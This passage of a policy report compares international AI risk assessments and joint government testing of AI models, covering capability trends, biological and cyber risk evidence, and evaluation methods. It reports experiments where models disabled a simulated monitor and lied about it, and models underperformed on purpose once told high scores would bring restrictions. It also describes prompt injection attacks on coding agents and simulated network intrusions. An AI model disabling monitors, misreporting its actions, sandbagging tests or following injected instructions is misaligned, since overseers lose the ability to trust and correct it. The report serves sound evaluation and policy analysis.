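More than 30 people write the report. Specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to advisers nominated by governments, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers decide which comments to adopt. No government can block a sentence, although British officials help run the secretariat.

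According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the United Nations each nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition. The countries were:

- Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine
- Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
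- Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates
- Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico

The United States had an adviser for the first edition but is not on this list, and the report gives no reason. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts. But the report no longer had an official in Washington who had helped to shape it and might have argued for its findings inside the government.

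### Forty scientists and a divided vote

The UN panel has a more formal basis. Governments promised such a panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the UN General Assembly created it in 2025 with resolution 79/325. The same resolution set up a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel must present its findings.

*UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reports that the UN picked 40 scientists from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and the other 74 member states abstaining or not voting. An American diplomat objected that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate. No finding could have answered this objection, because it concerned who should assess AI and came before the panel had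 found anything.

The 40 members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, although the US government opposed the panel. All members serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

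| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023; covers frontier risks and makes no specific policy recommendations | General Assembly resolution 79/325, 2025; covers opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain, without prescribing policy |
| Authors | More than 30 writers under a chair | 40 members, with help from UN staff in drafting |
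| Selection | Independent experts write; governments and three international bodies nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints members for three years |
| Government role | Comments through advisers; Britain helps to run the secretariat | Appoints members and receives the report; Germany, Japan and Spain helped to pay for it |
| Rule for disagreement | Contributors may differ, and the chair has final responsibility | "Broad consensus"; no member has to endorse every point |
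| Frequency | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with updates between | Yearly, with briefs on particular subjects |
| Status | Second full edition published | Preliminary report published; first comprehensive report due in 2027 |

Neither group works under a consensus rule like the one that let any delegation hold up the biological weapons experts in 1993. Governments also don't approve the groups' summaries line by line, as they do for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Without that step, scientists can write more quickly and frankly, but governments can more easily disown what the reports say.

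The two reports are also less independent of each other than they appear, so their agreement often reflects a single judgement. Bengio leads both, and two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The panel also cites that report repeatedly.

### Rising scores and shaky tests

The evidence on AI capabilities is abundant, and the two groups give largely similar accounts of it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports scores on three sets of test questions designed to be hard for AI. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The best score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent, and the best score on a set of advanced mathematics problems rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to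 88 per cent in 2026.

Test scores tend to overstate how useful an AI system is, because a developer may have accidentally trained it on the answers and because real work is messier than an exam. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". They found that systems which excelled at mathematics still miscounted objects in pictures and failed to recover from simple mistakes during long tasks.

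A more practical measure is how long a skilled person would need to do the jobs an AI system can finish. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs of about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. They cite a finding that the length of the jobs agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, a pace at which a figure in a yearly report is out of date well before the next edition.

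### How a biological warning changed as it travelled

Both groups had to describe the danger that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. The evidence on this danger is much weaker. The wording changed over 18 months.

| Publication | Claim | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, January 2025 | AI can write instructions for making pathogens and toxins that surpass plans by experts with doctorates | Practical use to novices is uncertain |
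| Safety Report update, October 2025 | AI could soon help users develop biological weapons | The evidence is "limited and contested" |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | AI can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions | It is hard to tell how far material barriers still hold people back |
| UN panel, July 2026 | AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered organisms | The extent of the risk is "poorly understood" |

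The comparison with experts came from OpenAI's tests of its own o1 model. Comparing written plans shows what a model knows, but it does not measure misuse uplift, the increase in what a person can actually do, because someone with an excellent plan may still be unable to keep a culture alive. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* therefore drew no conclusion about the benefit to novices. It also explained that better evidence was scarce because governments and companies keep much of it secret and the law often forbids the most direct experiments.

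The October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), was more open about the limits of its sources. It warned that many studies lacked peer review or independent replication. The series marks references from AI companies with an asterisk, and five of the seven that the update cites on this danger have one. Those studies may still be right, since companies have the best access to their own models and argue against their commercial interest when they report a danger. But the asterisks show readers how much depends on evidence that outsiders have not checked.

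The main new fact in the February 2026 edition was that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out the possibility that their models would help novices. This reasoning repeats the double negative of 1946. A company that cannot rule out a danger has found a limit of its tests, but has not shown that the danger is real. Bengio and colleagues reported the companies' reasoning accurately, but a minister who reads the report in a hurry will probably conclude that the companies had found evidence of danger.

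The UN panel then dropped the warning about the quality of the evidence. Its report introduces the claim about lower expertise with the words "Studies show" but names no study. Elsewhere it mentions possible help with biological threats and cites the October update, but does not repeat that the evidence was contested. The claim may well be right, and better studies may have appeared in the meantime, but a reader cannot tell which ones persuaded the panel. The panel's own caveat is about the size of the risk, while the October caveat was about whether the studies could be trusted at all.

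The panel's mandate also limited what it could examine. Resolution 79/325 excludes military uses, and the panel takes this to cover biological and chemical misuse in the military domain, so it discusses only groups and individuals outside governments. This leaves out some of the actors best able to use whatever help AI provides, since states have run the largest biological weapons programmes and have laboratories and staff that amateurs lack.

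### Cyberattacks and the number 84

The evidence is firmer in computer security because researchers can test an attack without hurting anyone. The panel reports that researchers got popular AI coding agents to carry out harmful commands in as many as 84 per cent of attempts in a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, *"Your AI, My Shell"*. They used *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that the agents would read, such as documentation.

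The study is good evidence that these tools are vulnerable, but 84 per cent was the highest rate rather than a typical one. The panel repeats the number later in its report as a "documented" success rate on "widely deployed" agents. The statement is correct, but a reader who starts there could mistake it for a record of real break-ins.

The panel relies even more on companies for its account of Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. It cites Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. According to this account, Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software, in code that automated tools had run five million times. Earlier in the same report, the panel complains that companies largely design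 the safety tests of their own products. Relying on companies matters less here than in biology, since other programmers can examine a published software flaw.

The panel reports a "1,000% surge" in the monthly discovery of flaws in Firefox, but the figures it cites rise from 20–30 security fixes a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, an increase of between 1,300 and 2,000 per cent. They also count fixes rather than discoveries, so they depend on how many engineers Mozilla assigned as well as on what the model found. The panel first met in March and published on 1 July. A longer review would have caught this kind of error, though nothing important depends on it.

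### Where the experts disagree

The widest disagreement is about *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only with extreme effort or sacrifice. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider human extinction a plausible result, while others think such scenarios will never happen. They trace the dispute to whether AI systems will become capable of undermining human control, whether they will tend to use that ability harmfully, and whether people will deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so.

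Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory experiments on capability in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about what they had done. These results show that models can behave this way under pressure, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers set out to provoke it. Bengio and colleagues concluded, before Mythos appeared, that the systems they reviewed could not yet cause a loss of control.

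Dividing the question this way lets a sceptic and a pessimist find where they disagree, which few earlier assessments of nuclear or biological technology did. The UN panel is vaguer, writing that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions. Nobody can give such a guarantee for most complicated software, so the statement is little help in judging how likely a disaster is. It still makes a striking headline, and Shein's article for eWeek, a technology news site, opened by reporting that nobody could guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

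The panel handles economic disagreement better, because economists have published numbers. The lowest forecasts have AI adding less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years. One investment bank expects world output to rise by 7 per cent, and in a scenario where machines can do every task, output grows tenfold while wages collapse. The panel also compares American data, in which workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs lost about 15 per cent of employment relative to others, with Danish data that show effects close to zero. It attributes the difference to the two countries' institutions. Institutions may be part of the reason, but the American figure covers only young workers, so age could also explain some of the difference.

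### When proof comes too late

Both groups argue that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A careful study might take 18 months from design to publication. In that time, the length of the jobs that AI can finish would grow about sixfold if it doubles every seven months, or about 23-fold if it doubles every four months. The study would then describe systems that few people still use.

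More testing will not fully solve the problem of late evidence, because some models can now tell when someone is testing them. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Evidence may therefore be wrong as well as late. The nuclear test experts of 1958 also had sparse data, but monitoring did not change how a bomb behaved.

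Bengio and colleagues warn that a government that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says much less about the risks of acting early. *Preliminary Report*, the web page that introduces the panel's findings, mentions only the danger that clear evidence will come too late.

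An obvious objection is that science cannot tell a government to act before the proof is in, because that is a choice about values. Suppose a precaution that costs C would prevent a harm of size H and probability p. A government that compares expected costs should act when p × H is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/H. Two governments that both estimate p at 5 per cent can still decide differently. If one considers the harm ten times as bad as the cost of the precaution, its threshold is 10 per cent and it waits. If the other considers the harm fifty times as bad, its threshold is 2 per cent and it acts.

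The calculation is more complicated because a government may learn more over time. If a harm is reversible, the government can wait, learn and repair the damage, but if it is permanent, waiting may remove the choice. The objection is sound, but it applies to waiting too, because a government that demands proof has also put a value on the harm, usually without saying so.

Bengio and colleagues mostly just describe the consequences of acting and of waiting. The UN panel, which must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", sometimes goes further. It writes that agents are a change that "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It also calls a UN-based platform a promising option for talks between governments and AI developers. These are opinions rather than findings. They may be sensible, but they give a government that already suspects the UN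 of overreaching an easy reason to dismiss the report's findings too.

### What governments have done with the reports

Both reports have clearly reached the lowest level of policy effect. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 Safety Report, which was on the programme of India's AI summit that month. The Australian Department of Industry's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated June 2026) presents the findings and names the Australian adviser. The UN panel released its report five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The resolution guaranteed the report an audience there, so its delivery is little evidence of its influence. The UN offered the full text in English and French and a summary in its six official languages, although the panel criticises AI for neglecting most of the world's languages.

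António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the report when he presented it, saying that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand". But the UN had created the panel, and the report supported a view he already held. The UN panel's use of the Safety Report is more interesting. The panel took both the argument and the phrase "evidence dilemma" from it, which shows influence on other scientists and on a UN text, but not on a government.

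The February vote shows where the US government stood before the panel's report appeared. If American officials later used the panel's findings to justify a policy, that would be a notable shift. Continued opposition would mean only that the report had not changed their minds.

China needed less persuading. It nominated an adviser to the Safety Report, and two Chinese scientists serve on the UN panel, so Chinese praise for either would be weak evidence of persuasion. Fudan University's commentary *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) describes the preliminary report as the first official product of a high-level mechanism for cooperation, but this academic view does not commit the Chinese government.

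Many developing countries wanted much of what the panel recommends before it met. In his foreword to the Safety Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw asked for fair access to computing power and data. The panel makes a similar case, reporting that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining 10. The reports could matter most in developing countries. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them poorer ones, take no part in the main international discussions on AI. Their governments often have few specialists, whereas British and American officials can consult AI institutes in their own countries.

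Even a large effect on laws or official decisions would be hard to prove. A synthesis takes its facts from other sources, so a legislator who repeats one of its findings could have found it in the original study or in a newspaper. The same problem applies to the 1946 report. Convincing evidence would be a draft law that changed after officials read the report, or a legal definition that copied its wording.

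Governments committed to creating the UN panel four months before the first full edition of the Safety Report, so that edition did not prompt their decision, although Bengio's interim report may have reassured them that such a review was practical. There is better evidence that the panel influenced the report, since Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition partly because the panel would cover the topics they left out.

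The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel's members will have had more than a year to prepare it, instead of three months. Their terms run until early 2029.

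## Joint testing of AI systems by government institutes

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union have been testing AI models together since 2024. By October 2026 they had published three joint exercises, from which they learned more about how to test models than about how dangerous the models were. The most striking result of 2026 came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) working alone. It reported in April that an AI model had taken over a simulated company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts.

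### Ten members and a new name

Institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to the network's mission statement (2024).

China and India are not members. Members can still test some Chinese models without China's help, because anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model. The Chinese company Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. The American institute has assessed it, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But members cannot test models that Chinese companies keep private, or find out whether Chinese testers would have reached the same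 results.

The American institute helped to lead the first exercise, commented on part of the analysis in the second and took no part in the third (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). By the time of the third, it had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Commerce Secretary had ordered it to concentrate on security and voluntary standards.

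In December 2025 CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego, where they confirmed a new name without the word "safety", the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) stated that CAISI took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Those aims would make it hard for China to join.

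The United States was still a member when the network met in Seoul in July 2026. The US institute has since changed its name again, to CAISSI. Its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. Other members may therefore learn less from American tests than before.

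### Three joint exercises

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three sets of questions, one of them in 14 languages |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia; Britain for hacking | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the main language tests | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages; hacking tasks |
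| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore, France, South Korea; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking | Two unnamed models in the main fraud and data-leak tests, two others for hacking | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |

In the pilot, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The second exercise tested whether safeguards also weaken in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers Cantonese, Farsi, Malay and Telugu, among other languages.

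Another AI model scored the answers, and people who knew each language checked its scores. Adan and colleagues report that the scoring model and the human checkers disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. The tested models sometimes gave a disclaimer and then part of the harmful instructions, so a scorer who looked mainly for a warning could pass an answer that someone who read to the end would fail.

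In the third exercise, the institutes tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. Some were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of messages, one of which contained a password. The agents' tools only simulated their effects, so no agent could send a real email or move real money.

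The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, ranging from about 33 to 57 per cent depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23 per cent. The best scores in the language exercise had reached about 99 per cent. The fall suggests that safeguards designed for conversation protect agents less well, but the figures exaggerate the danger because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks failed in one of these ways. The pass rate counts both unsafe behaviour and incompetence as failures, so it could rise simply because the next model is better at using tools.

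Scoring disagreements were larger than before. Depending on the language, one scoring model differed from the human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both tended to do worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When an agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, the scoring models classified the request as harmless. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the annotators counted this as partial compliance, but the models sometimes scored it as safe because the agent had not finished. The annotators also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent should send a doctor personal data without removing the patient's name.

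Not every country that took part ran tests. Kenyan researchers wrote ten new tasks about fraud for the agent exercise, translated the material into Kiswahili and annotated the results, but Singapore ran the models. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises, and could not tell whether the two countries had chosen this role. This division of labour weakens the results as a joint finding, because an error in Singapore's software could have affected every language. In the seismic trials of the Cold War, by contrast, each country operated its own stations. The tests that Australia, France and South Korea ran themselves are therefore more useful as checks than more annotations would have been.

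Adan and colleagues count no further joint exercise by October 2026. The network's output that year was guidance, starting in February, when its members published agreed practices for automated tests and a list of open questions. In July they completed their first best-practice document, which covers choosing tests, making results comparable, getting a model's best performance and keeping records. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they planned to address agents next.

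### How testers run an evaluation

Testers must first decide what they want to learn, then obtain a suitable version of the model. Through a company's ordinary online service, they see only the model's inputs and outputs. Governments can sometimes get more access. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Microsoft made a similar agreement with AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

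Test results depend heavily on whether the model's safeguards are on, because a model that refuses every request to hack a network may still be very good at hacking. Tests with the safeguards on show what an ordinary customer could get from the model. Turning them off lets testers learn what it could do for someone who had stolen it or found a way around its defences.

Next the testers build a *scaffold*, software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, so that the model can read an error message and try again. In the hacking part of the agent exercise, the models could use a command line and the programming language Python. Each model made ten attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The testers set the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choices are, to 0.7.

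Scoring is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as in a *capture-the-flag* task, where the model has to break into a program and find a hidden string of characters. Even then, testers have to decide how to count repeated attempts. Suppose a model succeeds 30 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. One institute could report 30 per cent and another 97 per cent, and both would be right. The lower figure measures the model's reliability, but the higher one is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying without getting caught.

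Finally, people read the transcripts. A model may have failed because a file was missing from the test computer, or because it stopped too soon. They could not tell these failures from a lack of skill by looking only at the score.

### Why competent testers disagree

The British, Australian and EU testers changed their settings one at a time to see which affected the results. Seah and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that most did not. Neither adding instructions to reason step by step nor removing one of the tools made a significant difference. A higher temperature lowered one model's performance but not the other's, probably because the second had extra settings that limited its randomness. The choice of test made the largest difference. Both models solved many tasks in Intercode but very few in the harder Cybench, so two institutes that picked different tests would have described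 the same model very differently.

The effect of a token limit depends on the model being tested. One model ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the limit hardly helped, because it had been using them on unproductive approaches. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI results in which older models stopped improving early, while the newest continued to make rapid progress beyond a million tokens. An institute that kept a limit suited to an older model could seriously underestimate a new one.

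Chance also makes institutes' results differ. On about half of the Intercode tasks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. If two institutes used identical methods to test a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent, and each made ten attempts, their numbers of successes would differ by three or more about 22 per cent of the time.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

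AISI's best-known test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on an imaginary company's computer network, which starts with finding out what is on the network and ends with controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted-access model, was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* quotes these figures, along with a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3.

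A *confidence interval* shows how uncertain the underlying success rate remains after only ten attempts. With three successes, the usual exact method excludes any rate so low that three or more successes would occur less than 2.5 per cent of the time, and any rate so high that three or fewer would occur that rarely.

| Version of Mythos Preview | Successes | Observed rate | 95 per cent interval |
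|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 30 per cent | About 7 to 65 per cent |
| May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 60 per cent | About 26 to 88 per cent |

The intervals overlap widely, but this alone does not show that the two rates are the same. A direct comparison is also inconclusive. If the two versions were equally capable and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement from 30 to 60 per cent.

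The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had done so, which is further evidence that the newer version was better. A large improvement between versions would not be surprising in a long attack, because a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model would need to succeed at each about 96.3 per cent of the time to finish 30 per cent of its attempts. Raising that to 98.4 per cent would double its rate of finishing. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative.

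One success shows that a model can carry out the whole attack under the test conditions, but a model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 31 per cent.

More attempts would narrow the intervals but not make the test more realistic. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. The attacker also already had a foothold in the network. The results are strong evidence of danger to small, badly defended companies whose networks an intruder has already entered. They do not show how the model would perform against a bank whose security staff were monitoring its network.

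### Access, secrecy and tests that wear out

The US and UK governments generally need developers' consent to test a model before its release, and CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary. Independent testers are in an even weaker position. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between them and the companies they assess, with possible conflicts of interest. In September more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted outside evaluators to have full control over what they publish, to disclose what access they had and to refuse any payment that depended on their findings.

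Access to a model is harder to arrange for ten governments than for one. A company that trusts the British government with an unreleased model may not want nine others to have it. The pilot and the main language tests avoided this problem by using open-weight models, but developers often guard their most capable models most closely.

Secrecy also limits what institutes can learn from each other. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model helps with a chemical weapon could help someone make one. The Canadian institute has argued that testers should be open about their aims and methods and withhold only the dangerous details. Another institute could then judge whether a test was sound, but could not repeat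 it.

Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that withholds its test data from developers, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. In October Scale AI presented DualChem, an unpublished set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best models answered about 67 per cent correctly. Keeping such questions secret preserves their value as tests, but other scientists cannot check their quality.

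Tests also become too easy. METR, an American non-profit, estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find a model's limit, testers need enough tasks that it fails, and tasks that take an expert several days are expensive to write and check. AISI has a milder form of the problem, since Mythos Preview has now completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, but not on every attempt.

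Developers may replace a model before several institutes have translated tasks, run them and agreed on the scores. A model can also change while keeping the same name. AISI pointed out that its two results for Mythos Preview came from different versions, and that a later version can change AISI's estimates as much as a new release can.

### What changed after the tests

The best evidence that government testing has had an effect comes from changes companies made to their safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that it had fixed, within one business day, two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. Anthropic reported the same month that it had redesigned some of its safeguards after British and American testers found a way around them. Both companies had an interest in advertising their cooperation, but the changes addressed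 specific weaknesses the testers had found.

The effect on releases is harder to show. Before AISI published its results, Anthropic had already announced that it would limit access to Mythos Preview, and it presented the restriction as its own decision. The Trump administration moved from leaving developers alone to testing more of their models before release. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) names Anthropic's announcement as a likely cause, along with changes in the White House staff. AISI's results may have made the announcement more credible, but there is no direct evidence that they influenced the American decision.

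Tests also did not lead to binding American rules. In September 2026 the heads of six companies signed a voluntary document at the White House promising to monitor their models and work with an outside evaluator. NPR reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already decided to expand outside evaluation after a series of incidents in which their systems misbehaved.

The joint exercises have had no known comparable effect, and their design made one unlikely. Seah and colleagues state that results and capabilities were not their main concern, and they withheld the names of the models. A minister who read that one model had failed more than three quarters of its tasks would not have known which company to contact. The French institute has since advised testers with limited resources to begin by asking what decision their work will inform and which results would change it.

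The joint exercises have changed how institutes test. After the language exercise, the organisers used two scoring models instead of one and kept the models' scores off the annotators' main sheets to avoid influencing them. Such methods could eventually affect the rules too, most directly in Europe, where the EU AI Office enforces the EU's AI law. The office was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

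## Why some findings are accepted and others ignored

AI companies fixed flaws that government testers found in their products, but the testers' joint exercises changed little outside the institutes that ran them. The nuclear and biological cases varied just as widely. Some scholars attribute these differences to how united the experts are, others to how readers judge a report, and others to the politics of the dispute. A comparison of thirteen cases gives each explanation some support. Findings rarely changed a decision unless the people who had to act had taken part in the study. It also helped if the dispute was really about facts, or if acting on the findings required little sacrifice.

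### Networks of experts

Haas (1992) attributes influence on policy to *epistemic communities*, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. A whole profession, such as economics, is too broad to qualify, but a group within it, such as Keynesian economists, may.

Experts can gain influence when leaders are uncertain. When leaders realize, after a crisis or a discovery, that their usual responses will not work, they cannot predict what a policy will do, or even which policy would help them stay in power, so they ask specialists. The specialists explain causes and consequences, and leaders use that explanation to work out their country's interests. If some of the specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their ideas can outlast the crisis.

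The journal issue examines seven groups of experts, in fields including whaling, food aid, the ozone layer and nuclear arms control. Its contributors compared officials' beliefs over time, and compared countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. Atmospheric scientists who worked for a company kept to their conclusions about ozone even though these hurt the company's immediate interests, which is better evidence for the theory than if they had agreed with their employer. But Haas also reports a limit that his colleague G. John Ikenberry found in post-war economic planning, where specialists could agree only on matters away from the main political struggle.

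The seismologists who designed the test-ban monitoring network fit much of this description. They worked together for twenty years, and many then joined the treaty organisation. The biologists who warned against mirror bacteria fit it even better, because they also agreed on a policy. The American scientists sent to Geneva in 1958 do not fit it, because officials chose them to balance supporters and opponents of a test ban.

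It is unclear how united a group of experts must be to count as an epistemic community. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American network with a key role in developing the idea of nuclear arms control, but describes it as several factions that shared some views and opposed common rivals. If such a loose alliance counts, so do most groups of advisers, and the theory explains much less. The research has not resolved this. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later work looked only at scientists, usually one case at a time. A single case can show that experts and officials ended up agreeing, but not what the officials would have done without the experts.

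A more serious objection is that leaders may listen only to experts who support what they already want. Haas replies that leaders cannot choose advisers this way when they do not know where their interests lie. The reply is reasonable, but it applies only while leaders are uncertain, and by the end of 1959 the American and Soviet governments both knew what they wanted the seismic data to show.

### What readers ask of a report

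In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) imagine one scientist advising one official. The scientist's work is useful only if it bears on a choice the official faces, which they call *salience*. If a second scientist disagrees, the official must decide whom to believe, so *credibility* matters too. If a second official must also act, both must think the study treated them fairly, which gives it *legitimacy*.

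Readers judge a report's credibility and relevance for themselves, so the same report can be accepted in one country and ignored in another. Officials who cannot check the science often judge its credibility by who took part and how they worked. A report that arrives after a decision is no longer relevant to it.

Cash and colleagues argue that failing badly on one test can ruin a report that passes the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, addressed questions that did not interest the governments it was written for, and they largely ignored it. The tests also conflict, because consulting officials makes a study more relevant but can make the science look political. The organisers of an American climate assessment dealt with this by first consulting regional groups about the questions, then leaving the analysis to experts.

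The evidence comes from case studies of water management in the United States, farm research, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a journal article by a group that included the same researchers, concludes that scientific efforts are more likely to be effective when they pass all three tests. The article drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on warning the public about eruptions.

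The weakness of this account is that nobody has specified the thresholds. Cash and colleagues say only that they exist and vary between issues and over time, so anyone can explain an ignored report afterwards by saying that it must have missed one. A report that passed all three and still failed would be a better test, and the scientific report of 1946 comes close. The negotiators had asked for it and scientists from both blocs had adopted it, although the Soviet member's reservation leaves some doubt about its credibility in Moscow. A more credible, relevant or fair report would still not have answered Andrei Gromyko's objections to the control plan.

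In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) introduced a book that compares assessments of subjects such as climate change, water and biodiversity. They began by defining influence as leading governments and others to adopt policies they would not otherwise have adopted, which is close to this report's definition of policy effect. They included assessments that seemed to have had little influence so they could compare them with the successes.

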